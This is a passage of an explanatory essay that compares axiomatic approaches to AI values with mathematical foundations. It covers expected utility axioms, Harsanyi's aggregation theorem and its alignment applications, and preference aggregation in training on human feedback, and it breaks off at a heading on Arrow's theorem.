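# Axiomatic approaches to AI values and the analogy with mathematical foundations

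## What does it mean to ground values in axioms, and what has mathematics to do with it?

An axiom is a starting assumption from which one derives other statements. Axiomatic approaches to AI values are attempts to state, in a short list of axioms, what a machine should value or how it should combine the values of the many people it serves, and to derive the rest by proof. Economists and philosophers developed most of the tools in the middle of the twentieth century to study rational choice, voting and the distribution of welfare. Computer scientists have adopted them more recently because training a language model on human judgements requires turning many conflicting judgements into the behaviour of one system.

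The axiomatic method has gone furthest in mathematics. Mathematicians have more or less agreed on a common set of axioms, and have learned a good deal about what no set of axioms can do. Whether people could reach similar agreement on ethics, and whether the same limits would apply, depends on how alike the two subjects are. Judging that requires a little formal logic.

### Axioms, proof and the parallel postulate

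Aristotle held that scientific knowledge should be deduced from a finite list of self-evident statements. For two thousand years, readers took Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek geometry textbook from about 300 BCE, as proof that this had been done. Euclid may not have agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry*, his word for his five postulates means "requests". The fifth, known as the parallel postulate, is also hard to call self-evident. According to this postulate, if a straight line crosses two others and the inner angles on one side add up to less than two right angles, the two lines meet on that side when extended far enough. A simpler equivalent is that through a point outside a given line there runs exactly one line that never meets it.

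It isn't obvious that straight lines that keep approaching each other must meet, since a hyperbola approaches its asymptotes forever without touching them. So mathematicians tried to derive the parallel postulate from Euclid's other assumptions. In the seventeenth century, John Wallis managed it only by assuming that figures of the same shape can come in different sizes, which needs proof as much as the postulate does. Girolamo Saccheri assumed that the postulate was false and derived consequences, hoping for a contradiction. He stopped at a consequence he declared "repugnant to the nature of the straight line", but he had not found a contradiction.

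In the 1820s Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai, working separately, stopped looking for the contradiction and developed the geometry in which the parallel postulate fails. In this geometry the angles of a triangle add up to less than two right angles, there are no rectangles, and no triangle can exceed a certain area. It remained to show that the geometry was consistent, meaning that nobody could ever derive a contradiction from it. Felix Klein gave the clearest answer in the 1870s. His model is the inside of a circle on an ordinary Euclidean plane, where the "points" are the points inside the circle and the "lines" are its chords. The parallel postulate is false in this model because, given a chord and a point not on it, many chords pass through the point without meeting the first one inside the circle. Klein supplied a way of measuring distance, with the rim infinitely far away, under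 which Euclid's other axioms hold and every theorem of Lobachevsky's geometry is true of the disc.

Logicians call an interpretation like this, in which all the axioms on a list are true, a model of those axioms. Klein's disc shows that Lobachevsky's geometry is consistent if Euclid's is, because any contradiction in Lobachevsky's geometry would reappear as a contradiction about chords in Euclid's. The disc also ends the search for a proof of the parallel postulate from the other axioms. Those axioms hold in the disc, so anything derived from them must hold there too, but the parallel postulate is false there. Nor can the postulate be refuted from the other axioms, since it is true along with them in the ordinary plane. Logicians call a statement logically independent of a set of axioms when, like the parallel postulate, it can be neither proved nor refuted from them.

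Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, gives the same definitions in general form to address a question about fairness between generations. Zame illustrates them with the surface of a sphere, where great circles serve as lines. This popular example is less clean than the disc because two great circles always cross twice, so another Euclidean assumption fails along with the parallel postulate.

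The argument works only because a proof does not depend on what its words refer to. Moritz Pasch insisted in 1882 that a proof has a gap if any step relies on the diagram. David Hilbert, whose axioms for Euclid's geometry appeared in 1899, wrote that the points could be the system "love, law, chimney-sweep", provided the axioms held of it. The logician Gottlob Frege objected that this tampered with the natural meaning of the words. His worry has some force in ethics, because a theorem about "better than" is a theorem about any relation that obeys the axioms, even one that has nothing to do with goodness.

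A recent proof shows how far mathematicians can now take Pasch's standard. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules passed the check and that the theorem rests on exactly three axioms, one of them an axiom of choice. A day after the release, the Lean community certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Such an audit leaves almost no room for doubt about the derivation, so any remaining doubt must be about the axioms, which the computer cannot check.

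The usual axioms of mathematics are called ZFC, for Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the Axiom of Choice. They are statements about sets, or collections of things, and mathematicians can build most of their subject on them. But they leave some questions open, including the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set of real numbers has a size strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers (two sets have the same size if one can pair off their members). Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that nobody can refute the hypothesis from ZFC, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that nobody can prove it from ZFC either, assuming in both cases that ZFC is consistent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Continuum Hypothesis*). Mathematicians can add an axiom that makes the hypothesis true or one that makes it false. Wolchover reports in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems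 Truly Mean?* that logicians disagree about which to choose, and that some think there is nothing left to find out.

### Preferences, gambles and groups

Axioms about values usually start from a preference ranking, which orders options from worse to better and allows ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and Cardiff to Bangkok. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be assigned 1, 2 and 3, or equally 1, 2 and 300, because so far the numbers represent only the order.

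To get at how much better one option is than another, Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought in gambles. Say the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok lands at 3/4. This takes for granted that people value a lottery at the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on preferences, the expected utility axioms:

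- Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other. Someone who cannot say how teaching two more people to read compares with two more people reaching the age of sixty violates it.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A traveller who liked Amsterdam better than Cardiff, while keeping the other two preferences, would pay to swap round in a circle and end up where the trip began, only poorer.
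- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. People who cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill accept a tiny chance of death for a small gain.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when one mixes each of them, at the same odds, with the same third outcome. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

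They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of *p* × *u*(outcome) over its possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. The preferences determine *u* except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

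That exception is important because two travellers can have identical numbers for the three cities even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad option. The four axioms provide no way to compare the two travellers' utilities, so they don't yet justify adding those utilities together, which John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is usually taken to support.

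Independence is the axiom people most famously violate. In a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, one of a hundred tickets is drawn, and people choose between $2,400 whichever ticket comes up and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many take the sure money. If the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is then removed from both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. This violates Independence, because the change affected both options equally, yet a fair number of them see nothing wrong with their choices even after this is pointed out. So even the best-known axioms for a single person's values are less widely accepted than Euclid's first four postulates.

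For groups, nearly every list of conditions also includes the Pareto principle and anonymity. Under the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. If all the members of a household would rather eat at seven than at nine, the household should rank seven above nine. Pareto indifference is the version for ties, under which two options that everyone finds equally good must rank equally for the group. Anonymity requires that swapping which person has which welfare level makes no difference to the ranking, so Ann at 10 and Bob at 4 is exactly as good as Ann at 4 and Bob at 10. In voting, the corresponding condition is that the result stays the same when voters exchange ballots. Zame applies the idea to generations, following Henry Sidgwick, who argued that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness.

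Companies that train language models on human feedback face a group problem of this kind, even if it looks like statistics. They show people a prompt with two possible outputs and ask which is better. Then they fit a reward model, a function *r* that gives every output a score, so that the scores predict the answers. In the usual version, named after Bradley and Terry, the predicted chance that a person prefers output *y* to output *z* is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. The method assumes that there is one true scale of quality and that disagreement is noise around it. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this breaks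 down when the people comparing hold different values. If there are just two answers to a question about assisted dying, and 60 per cent of comparisons favour the first, its fitted score will be about 0.4 higher, whether everybody wavers or six people in ten firmly prefer the first answer and four firmly prefer the second. The fitting therefore settles a dispute among people by a rule that nobody chose. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call this a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". They add that training a model on a written list of principles, a "constitution", only moves the question to who has a say in the list.

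### Three jobs for an axiom

An axiom can serve as a foundation from which people derive everything else in a subject, as Euclid's postulates did for geometry and ZFC does for most of mathematics. A person who rejects such an axiom loses the reason for accepting whatever depends on it.

An axiom can also serve as a test of an existing rule. Dictatorship, where one fixed voter decides, fails anonymity. A rule that requires two thirds of the votes for a change fails neutrality, the requirement to treat the options alike. Failing an axiom is not always a flaw. For example, a jury that needs a large majority to convict violates neutrality on purpose, to favour the accused.

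A list of axioms can also characterise a rule, meaning that only that rule satisfies them all. The standard early example is Kenneth May's 1952 theorem about votes between two options, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states in full. May asked for a rule that handles every possible pattern of votes, treats voters alike (anonymity) and options alike (neutrality), and responds positively to votes, so that a change of mind in favour of an option never hurts it and always breaks a tie its way. Majority rule is the only one. To see why when the number of voters is even, note that anonymity means only the totals count, and neutrality means an even split must be a tie. If one voter then changes sides, positive responsiveness breaks the tie, and further changes in the same direction cannot undo that. Anyone who rejects majority rule must therefore reject at least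 one of the four conditions. When no rule satisfies a list of axioms, the result is an impossibility theorem. The best known is Kenneth Arrow's, on rankings of three or more options.

Research traditions use axioms for different purposes, and it is easy to misread one by the standards of another. Set theorists want axioms to serve as foundations. Decision theorists prove characterisations, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's "if and only if" result, but many then treat the axioms as a foundation too, holding that anyone who accepts the four axioms is committed to maximising expected utility. Harsanyi's theorem can also be read both ways. In social choice theory, the study of how groups decide, the characterisation theorem is now the typical formal result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The field also has a direct link to logic, because Arrow had learned the theory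 of relations from the logician Alfred Tarski. Population ethicists, who compare possible populations of different sizes, mostly use axioms as tests, and have found that the tests conflict with one another.

Nearly all axiomatic work on training language models uses axioms as tests. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes axiomatic guarantees as a way to compare aggregation rules. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm whose reward models produce fewer violations of two voting axioms, one of them a form of the Pareto principle. Reducing violations is a sensible aim when axioms are tests, but not when they are a foundation, because a single false axiom can undermine any theorem derived from it. The analogy with mathematical foundations therefore fits most of this work only loosely, and fits best where someone claims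 that a machine's values should follow from the axioms.

### Independence and completeness

Logicians and choice theorists use "independence" for unrelated things. In logic, the parallel postulate is independent of the rest of Euclid's axioms. In decision theory, Independence is the axiom about mixing lotteries that Allais's subjects violate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* defines Arrow's "independence of irrelevant alternatives" as the condition that the social comparison of two options may depend only on how individuals rank those two. From here on, "logically independent" has the logician's sense, and the two choice-theoretic conditions keep their full names, the Independence axiom of expected utility and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

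Completeness causes more trouble, because both senses could apply to the same moral theory. A theory is incomplete if its axioms neither prove nor refute some statement in its own language, as ZFC neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis. Gödel's incompleteness theorems are about this kind of incompleteness. A ranking is incomplete if it has gaps, which are pairs of options where neither is better and the two are not equally good. If a theory proves that a career in music is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to one in law, the ranking has a gap there, even though the theory settles how the two careers compare.

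### An old comparison

Philosophers compared moral with mathematical knowledge long before any of these theorems. Clarke-Doane (2024) notes in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* that Plato likened knowledge of the Good to knowledge of geometry in the *Meno* and the *Republic*. In the seventeenth century, Spinoza wrote his *Ethics* in Euclid's style, with axioms and proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, after Lobachevsky developed a non-Euclidean geometry, philosophers who hoped to deduce right and wrong from self-evident principles could no longer cite Euclid as having achieved that kind of certainty in another field. In 1903 G. E. Moore compared ethics with arithmetic instead. Someone who starts by making 5 + 7 equal 25 will conclude that 5 + 7 + 9 is 34, and nobody is surprised or starts to doubt arithmetic. Moore thought that people who disagreed with him about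 ethics had made the same kind of mistake, and that the only difference was that it is far harder to persuade anyone of a mistake in ethics.

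## Must a machine that serves many people add up their utilities?

A household robot that works for both Ann and Bob will sometimes have to choose between what Ann wants and what Bob wants. One policy is to give each of them a utility function, add the two functions and do whatever makes the total largest. Utilitarians have long recommended something similar for society. But as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025), John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took the adding for granted when they argued for utilitarianism. The economist John Harsanyi argued for it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by deriving a sum of utilities from premises that do not mention addition.

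His aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Every person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected utility axioms.
- The collective ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- Pareto indifference holds for lotteries.

Let *V*₁, …, *V*ₙ be utility functions for the *n* people and *V* a utility function for the collective ranking, all of the kind that values a lottery at the average of its prizes. Then there are numbers *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ and *c* such that, for every lottery *L*,

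*V*(*L*) = *c* + *w*₁*V*₁(*L*) + *w*₂*V*₂(*L*) + … + *w*ₙ*V*ₙ(*L*).

So collective utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, with the same weights in every situation. The constant never affects a comparison, and the three premises allow a weight to be zero or negative. Pitis (2023) deliberately chooses this weak version in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. It allows the collective ranking to go against a sociopath's preference when everyone else is indifferent between two options. Making all the weights positive requires the stronger premise that an option is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

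### Where the addition comes from

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that needs hardly any algebra. Put Ann's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1, and do the same for Bob. Write (*a*, *b*) for an outcome that gives Ann utility *a* and Bob utility *b*, and set the collective utility of (0, 0) at 0, which makes the constant disappear. In condensed form, the proof then runs as follows:

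1. Compare two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads brings (*a*, *b*) and tails brings (0, 0). In the "separate" toss, heads brings (*a*, 0) and tails brings (0, *b*). Either way Ann has an even chance of *a* and Bob has an even chance of *b*. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so by Pareto indifference the collective ranking is too.
2. The collective utility of a lottery is the average over its outcomes. So half of *V*(*a*, *b*) equals half of *V*(*a*, 0) plus half of *V*(0, *b*), and doubling gives *V*(*a*, *b*) = *V*(*a*, 0) + *V*(0, *b*).
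3. Ann is indifferent between (*a*, 0) for sure and a lottery that brings (1, 0) with probability *a* and (0, 0) otherwise. Bob gets his worst outcome in every case, so he is indifferent as well. By Pareto indifference again, *V*(*a*, 0) = *a* × *V*(1, 0). In the same way, *V*(0, *b*) = *b* × *V*(0, 1).
4. Call *V*(1, 0) Ann's weight, *w*₁, and *V*(0, 1) Bob's weight, *w*₂. Then *V*(*a*, *b*) = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*.

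Most of this is ordinary arithmetic with probabilities. The ethical claim is that, when comparing the tosses, it makes no difference whether Ann and Bob win and lose together or one wins at the other's expense.

The proof also assumes that the outcomes (*a*, 0) and (0, *b*) exist whenever (*a*, *b*) does. Harsanyi relied on this assumption from the start but stated it only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it is harmless, since ethical theory can consider situations that are merely possible. Mathematicians have proved the 1955 version without it, although the weights may not be unique in that case.

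### Equality and fair lotteries

Suppose option A gives Ann and Bob utilities (1, 0), B gives them (0, 1) and C gives them (0.5, 0.5). A fair coin flip between A and B gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the flip and C. Pareto indifference then requires the collective to be indifferent too, even though the flip always leaves one person with 1 and the other with 0, while C gives them equal utilities.

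People who care about equality of outcomes will say that C is better than the flip. If it is, then by the continuity axiom an option slightly worse than C, say (0.49, 0.49), is also better than the flip. But Ann and Bob both prefer the flip to that option, so an egalitarian planner would have to overrule them. The egalitarian can reply that Ann and Bob agree only because neither knows yet who will lose, and that once the coin has landed one of them will wish for the equal split. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that several philosophers therefore keep the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles.

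In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to a different premise, the Independence axiom of expected utility. Suppose there is a single dose of medicine, and Ann and Bob have equal weights, so giving it to Ann (A) is as good as giving it to Bob (B). Tossing a coin seems fairer than simply giving Ann the dose, because the coin gives Bob a chance. But Independence requires A and B to stay equally good when one mixes each of them, at even odds, with A. Mixing A with A just gives A, and mixing B with A gives the coin toss, so tossing the coin is no better than giving Ann the dose.

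A planner who agrees with Diamond could multiply the two expected utilities instead of adding them. A and B each score 0, and the flip scores 0.25. This rule satisfies Pareto indifference and ranks one option above another whenever both people prefer it. It violates only the Independence axiom. C also scores 0.25, so someone can agree with Diamond about fair chances and still see nothing wrong with unequal outcomes.

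Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, follows the dispute from Diamond through Amartya Sen to Harsanyi's response in 1975. Harsanyi argued that anyone who accepts the axiom for individual choices has no good reason to drop it when choosing for a society, and that treating lotteries as morally valuable would lead to absurd policies. Preferring the coin toss also creates a problem once the coin lands. If it comes up for Ann, the planner again has a choice between giving her the dose and tossing a coin, and a planner who ranks the toss higher will keep tossing forever. Diamond's side can answer that Bob has already had his chance. That seems to me to be how people think about fair lotteries, but it means that the ranking has to take the past into account.

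### The theorem in AI alignment

An early application to AI is AlexMennen's (2013) forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. It discussed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. AlexMennen argued that such an AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, because otherwise it could pick an option that everyone finds worse than another. In reply to readers who wanted the AI to value equality too, AlexMennen held that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, and that their utility functions already reflect this aversion.

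A commenter answered with an example about bargaining. One agent wants a universe full of paperclips and another wants a universe full of staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of getting its way. An AI that makes neither agent worse off than the fight would cannot simply choose paperclips or staples, since either choice would leave one agent with nothing. It has to prefer an even lottery to both, which no expected utility maximiser can do. Diamond's coin flip has the same pattern, but here the reason for the lottery is that people who could shut a project down will not accept one that leaves them worse off. The agents could toss a coin first and then build an AI that serves only the winner, but then the agents, rather than the AI, would be making the compromise.

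The computer scientists Critch and Russell (2017) treated the theorem as a design question in *Servant of Many Masters*. They considered companies or countries that might share one AI system instead of racing to build their own, and would want to know how much priority it would give each owner.

In *Complete Class*, Demski (2018) reached a similar sum without assuming that the group has a collective ranking. Suppose two people can choose between (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2), where each pair lists their utilities. Both should prefer a coin flip between the first two options to (2, 2), because the flip gives each of them an expected utility of 5.5. Lotteries let the group reach every point on the straight line between any two options, so the reachable points form a shape without dents. At any point on the edge of this shape where one person can gain only if the other loses, a straight line can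 touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights, and no reachable point has a higher weighted sum than the point where the line touches.

A commenter, jessicata, pointed out that this is weaker than it looks. Any efficient choice maximises a sum of utilities under some set of weights, but the group need not have chosen it that way. In the medicine example, a bargaining rule might pick a fair coin flip between A and B. Every biased flip has the same total utility, so maximising the sum doesn't explain why the rule picked the fair one. Demski largely agreed.

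In *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Karnofsky (2022) explained the theorem to people who want to do as much good as possible. He stressed its implication that bednets for a million similar people are worth a million times as much as a bednet for one, and that a large enough group outweighs every other consideration.

Karnofsky also gave an example in which the Pareto principle rules out giving any weight to a promise itself. Suppose persons A and B have utilities (50, 10) if A breaks a promise to B, and (10, 20) if A keeps it. In a separate case, the two find an object that is more useful to A. Their utilities are (49.9, 10) if A gets the object and (10.1, 20) if B gets it. Many people would give it to A. But breaking the promise is slightly better for A than getting the object, and equally good for B, while keeping the promise is slightly worse for A than letting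 B have the object, and equally good for B. So anyone who would give A the object must also prefer that A break the promise. Some people accept this and say that real promises matter because of their further consequences. Karnofsky is less sure, and finds the Pareto principle more doubtful than the expected utility axioms. Karnofsky also sees a weakness in the assumption of a fixed set of people, which fails when a choice affects who will exist.

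The theorem is also a poor guide to how companies should combine the judgements they collect in training. Its premises concern what each person wants or what is good for them. But companies often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmful, and a rater who calls an answer harmful is not reporting a loss of personal welfare. If most raters fail to notice an insult to a minority, adding up their ratings will not maximise welfare. Giving extra weight to the ratings of the people the insult would hurt may do more for total welfare, since they know more about its effects.

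Even as a distant goal, a single AI that maximises everyone's total utility has practical problems. Its developers would have to build it against their own commercial interests, and it would concentrate a great deal of power. An alternative is many systems, each following rules that people with different values can accept for their own reasons.

### Whose units?

Someone who accepts all three premises still does not know what the machine should do, because the theorem does not specify the weights. Karnofsky illustrates this with a choice between giving two people utilities (10, 20) and giving them (25, 10). The totals are 30 and 35, so the second option wins. But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, and multiplying the second person's utilities by ten changes the totals to 210 and 125, so the first option wins.

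Equal weights require comparing how well off different people are. If such comparisons make sense, one can add anonymity, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that everyone's utilities then belong on a single scale, with no extra weights. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, call this separate result Harsanyi's utilitarian theorem and keep the name "social aggregation theorem" for the version with unknown weights. Discussions of AI mostly cite the version with unknown weights, which allows Ann's utility to count a thousand times as much as Bob's.

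Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining someone who chooses for society with an equal chance of being any of its members. Karnofsky notes that it isn't clear what it would mean to have a chance of being somebody else, let alone a chicken. He prefers to choose weights that seem reasonable and admit that they have no deeper justification.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, instead add axioms that determine the weights. Their rules scale each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then add them to rank the options collectively. The ranking can depend heavily on which options are included when finding the worst and the best. They borrow an example in which four healthy children get 1,001 toys each under option *x* and 1,000 under option *y*, while a fifth child dies under *x* and recovers under *y*. If only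 *x* and *y* count, each healthy child gives *x* a 1 and *y* a 0, and *x* wins by four to one. If imaginary options in which one of the other children dies are also included, an extra toy barely changes a healthy child's score, and *y* wins by nearly five to four. Peitler and Schlag have axioms for both ways of scaling, so someone still has to decide which set to use before the axioms can settle whether *x* or *y* wins.

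### Is utility the same as welfare?

Sen, and later John Weymark, raised a different objection. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, but the utilities in the theorem are numbers that represent preferences over lotteries. The premises don't guarantee that twice the utility means twice the welfare.

Suppose that utility is the square root of welfare, and compare a society in which two people have 5 units of welfare each with one in which one person has 10 and the other has none. Total welfare is the same in both. Total utility is about 4.5 in the equal society and 3.2 in the unequal one, so a planner who follows the theorem will choose the equal society. The planner is then following prioritarianism rather than utilitarianism. Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

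Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but think the theorem is still important because it links attitudes toward inequality with attitudes toward risk. With a square-root function, people should turn down a gamble with equal chances of doubling their welfare and reducing it to zero. With a linear function, the gamble is exactly as good as keeping their current welfare, and the planner is a utilitarian. So a planner who is averse to inequality in welfare must hold that each person should be averse to risk in their own welfare to the same degree.

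Deriving utilitarianism from the theorem would require showing that people should be neutral about such gambles, which seems implausible at first. As an alternative, the philosopher John Broome has suggested that there may be no fact about whether one life goes twice as well as another until somebody chooses a unit, just as "twice the size" is ambiguous for a box. We could then define amounts of welfare by people's attitudes to risk, which would make Harsanyi's sum a sum of welfare by definition. This saves the formula but provides less of an independent reason to believe that welfare should be added.

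### When people disagree about the facts

The theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and Critch and Russell show what goes wrong when people do not. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green.

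If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, but a robot cannot follow it if it sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Whatever the colour, such a robot splits the cake if the weights are roughly equal and gives it all to the same person if they are unequal enough. At the weights where these two options tie, it can choose between them by colour, but Critch and Russell show that one of the owners still has an expected utility of at most 20.

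Critch and Russell replace Harsanyi's fixed weights with weights that change as the robot makes observations. The robot evaluates each owner's prospects using that owner's beliefs, and it multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner had given to what the robot has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10 and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is efficient, meaning no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for another, exactly when it follows this rule for some starting weights. If the owners share the same beliefs, their weights shrink by the same factor and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum. Critch published an earlier version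 of the result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017).

In effect, the owners bet their influence over the machine on their beliefs. Demski finds this rather harsh, since an owner with bad predictions can lose nearly all influence. The owners' agreement may also not deserve much respect, since they agree only because each expects to win, and they can't both be right. Whatever the colour of the cake, the policy they both like produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40.

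A machine that has better information than its owners could use its own probabilities to work out what each owner would want. AlexMennen suggested this in the forum debate, and Pitis makes a similar suggestion. This would restore the conditions of the theorem, but the machine would then sometimes reject a policy that all its owners prefer. Giving the collective a compromise set of beliefs would not avoid the choice either. As Peitler and Schlag recount, Mongin proved in the 1990s that when people differ in both tastes and beliefs, a collective ranking cannot in general satisfy the Pareto principle and also maximise expected utility under a single set of beliefs.

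### When people differ in patience

Pitis found a related problem involving time. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Designers usually use Markovian rewards, which depend only on the present state and action. A discount factor determines how much value a reward loses with each step of delay.

Pitis's example is an agent that combines two objectives, work and play. A day of play earns 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. A day of work earns 0.3, and each day of delay takes off only a tenth. Adding up the two objectives over an endless future gives these totals:

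| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same rewards, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

To stick to the original plan, the agent would have to remember that a day has passed and reduce the weight of play relative to work to 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent, of what it was. Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose that each objective and the combined ranking satisfy the expected utility axioms, that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences, that Pareto indifference holds, and that every objective counts for something. Then Markovian rewards can be combined into a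 Markovian reward only if all the objectives have the same discounting. Otherwise the agent needs some record of the past, and Pitis shows that one extra number per objective is enough.

This solution has a drawback if the objectives belong to different people. After ten steps, the less patient person's relative weight would be below 0.3 per cent, so the machine would in practice serve only the more patient one. Pitis suggests that a machine serving several generations might give up some consistency over time to treat later generations more fairly.

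### When the premises hold only roughly

No real group or machine satisfies Harsanyi's premises exactly, but his conclusion still holds approximately when the Pareto condition is only slightly violated. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allows the collective to go against a unanimous judgement to a limited extent. If everyone finds *x* at least as good as *y*, the collective utility of *x* may be lower than that of *y* by at most ε. Nascimento proves that some weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, then lies within ε/2 of the collective utility for every option.

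For example, if collective utility runs from 0 to 100 and violations never exceed 4 points, a weighted sum will match it to within 2 points everywhere. If violations can reach 100 points, the result is trivial, because a constant 50 is always within 50 points of the collective utility. So a developer who could measure the largest violation would know how far the system was from maximising a weighted sum. The result requires the people and the collective to satisfy the expected utility axioms exactly, and it doesn't determine the weights.

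McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas give up the expected utility axioms altogether. They start from a single ranking of the prospects a person might face, where a prospect is a lottery over levels of welfare. This ranking applies to everyone, so it already includes comparisons between people. One might take it from people's idealised preferences, for instance, or from the judgement of an impartial planner. They then impose three axioms on the collective ranking:

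- Anteriority: if two lotteries give every person the same prospect, they are equally good.
- Reduction to Prospects: if everyone faces the same prospect and is certain to end up equally well off, the collective ranks the lotteries as the individual ranking does.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: if a lottery leads to one of two further lotteries, swapping people's places within one of them makes no difference.

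For a fixed population, exactly one collective ranking satisfies these axioms. It ranks lotteries by the prospect of someone who has an equal chance of being each member of the group. To prove this, McCarthy and colleagues shuffle everyone's places at random, which by Two-Stage Anonymity leaves the lottery equally good. After the shuffle, everyone faces the same averaged prospect. By Anteriority, the shuffled lottery is as good as one in which everyone faces that prospect and is certain to get the same result as everyone else. Reduction to Prospects then ranks that equal lottery by the prospect everyone shares.

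This rule gives Harsanyi's sum if the individual ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms, but otherwise the result may be very different from a sum. For example, an extremely cautious individual ranking, which compares the chances of the worst results first, leads to a collective ranking that gives priority to the worst-off person. The approach also works for individual rankings that leave some pairs of options uncompared.

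Suppose the numbers in options A, B and C now stand for welfare. A random member of the group has an even chance of 1 or 0 under A, and 0.5 for certain under C, so a cautious individual ranking makes C better than the coin flip. That meets part of the egalitarian's complaint, but Diamond's complaint remains, because a random member has the same prospect whether the planner gives Ann the medicine or tosses a coin for it. Two-Stage Anonymity is enough to make the two choices equally good, even without the Independence axiom. A machine that followed McCarthy and colleagues' axioms would therefore not have to add up utilities, but it would still rank tossing the coin no higher than giving Ann the medicine.

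## Which voting axioms does training on human feedback satisfy or break?

Harsanyi's theorem starts from utilities, but annotators who compare a language model's answers report only which of two answers they prefer. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule that uses only rankings can meet a short list of modest-looking conditions. The same limits apply to training on human feedback.

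### Arrow's theorem

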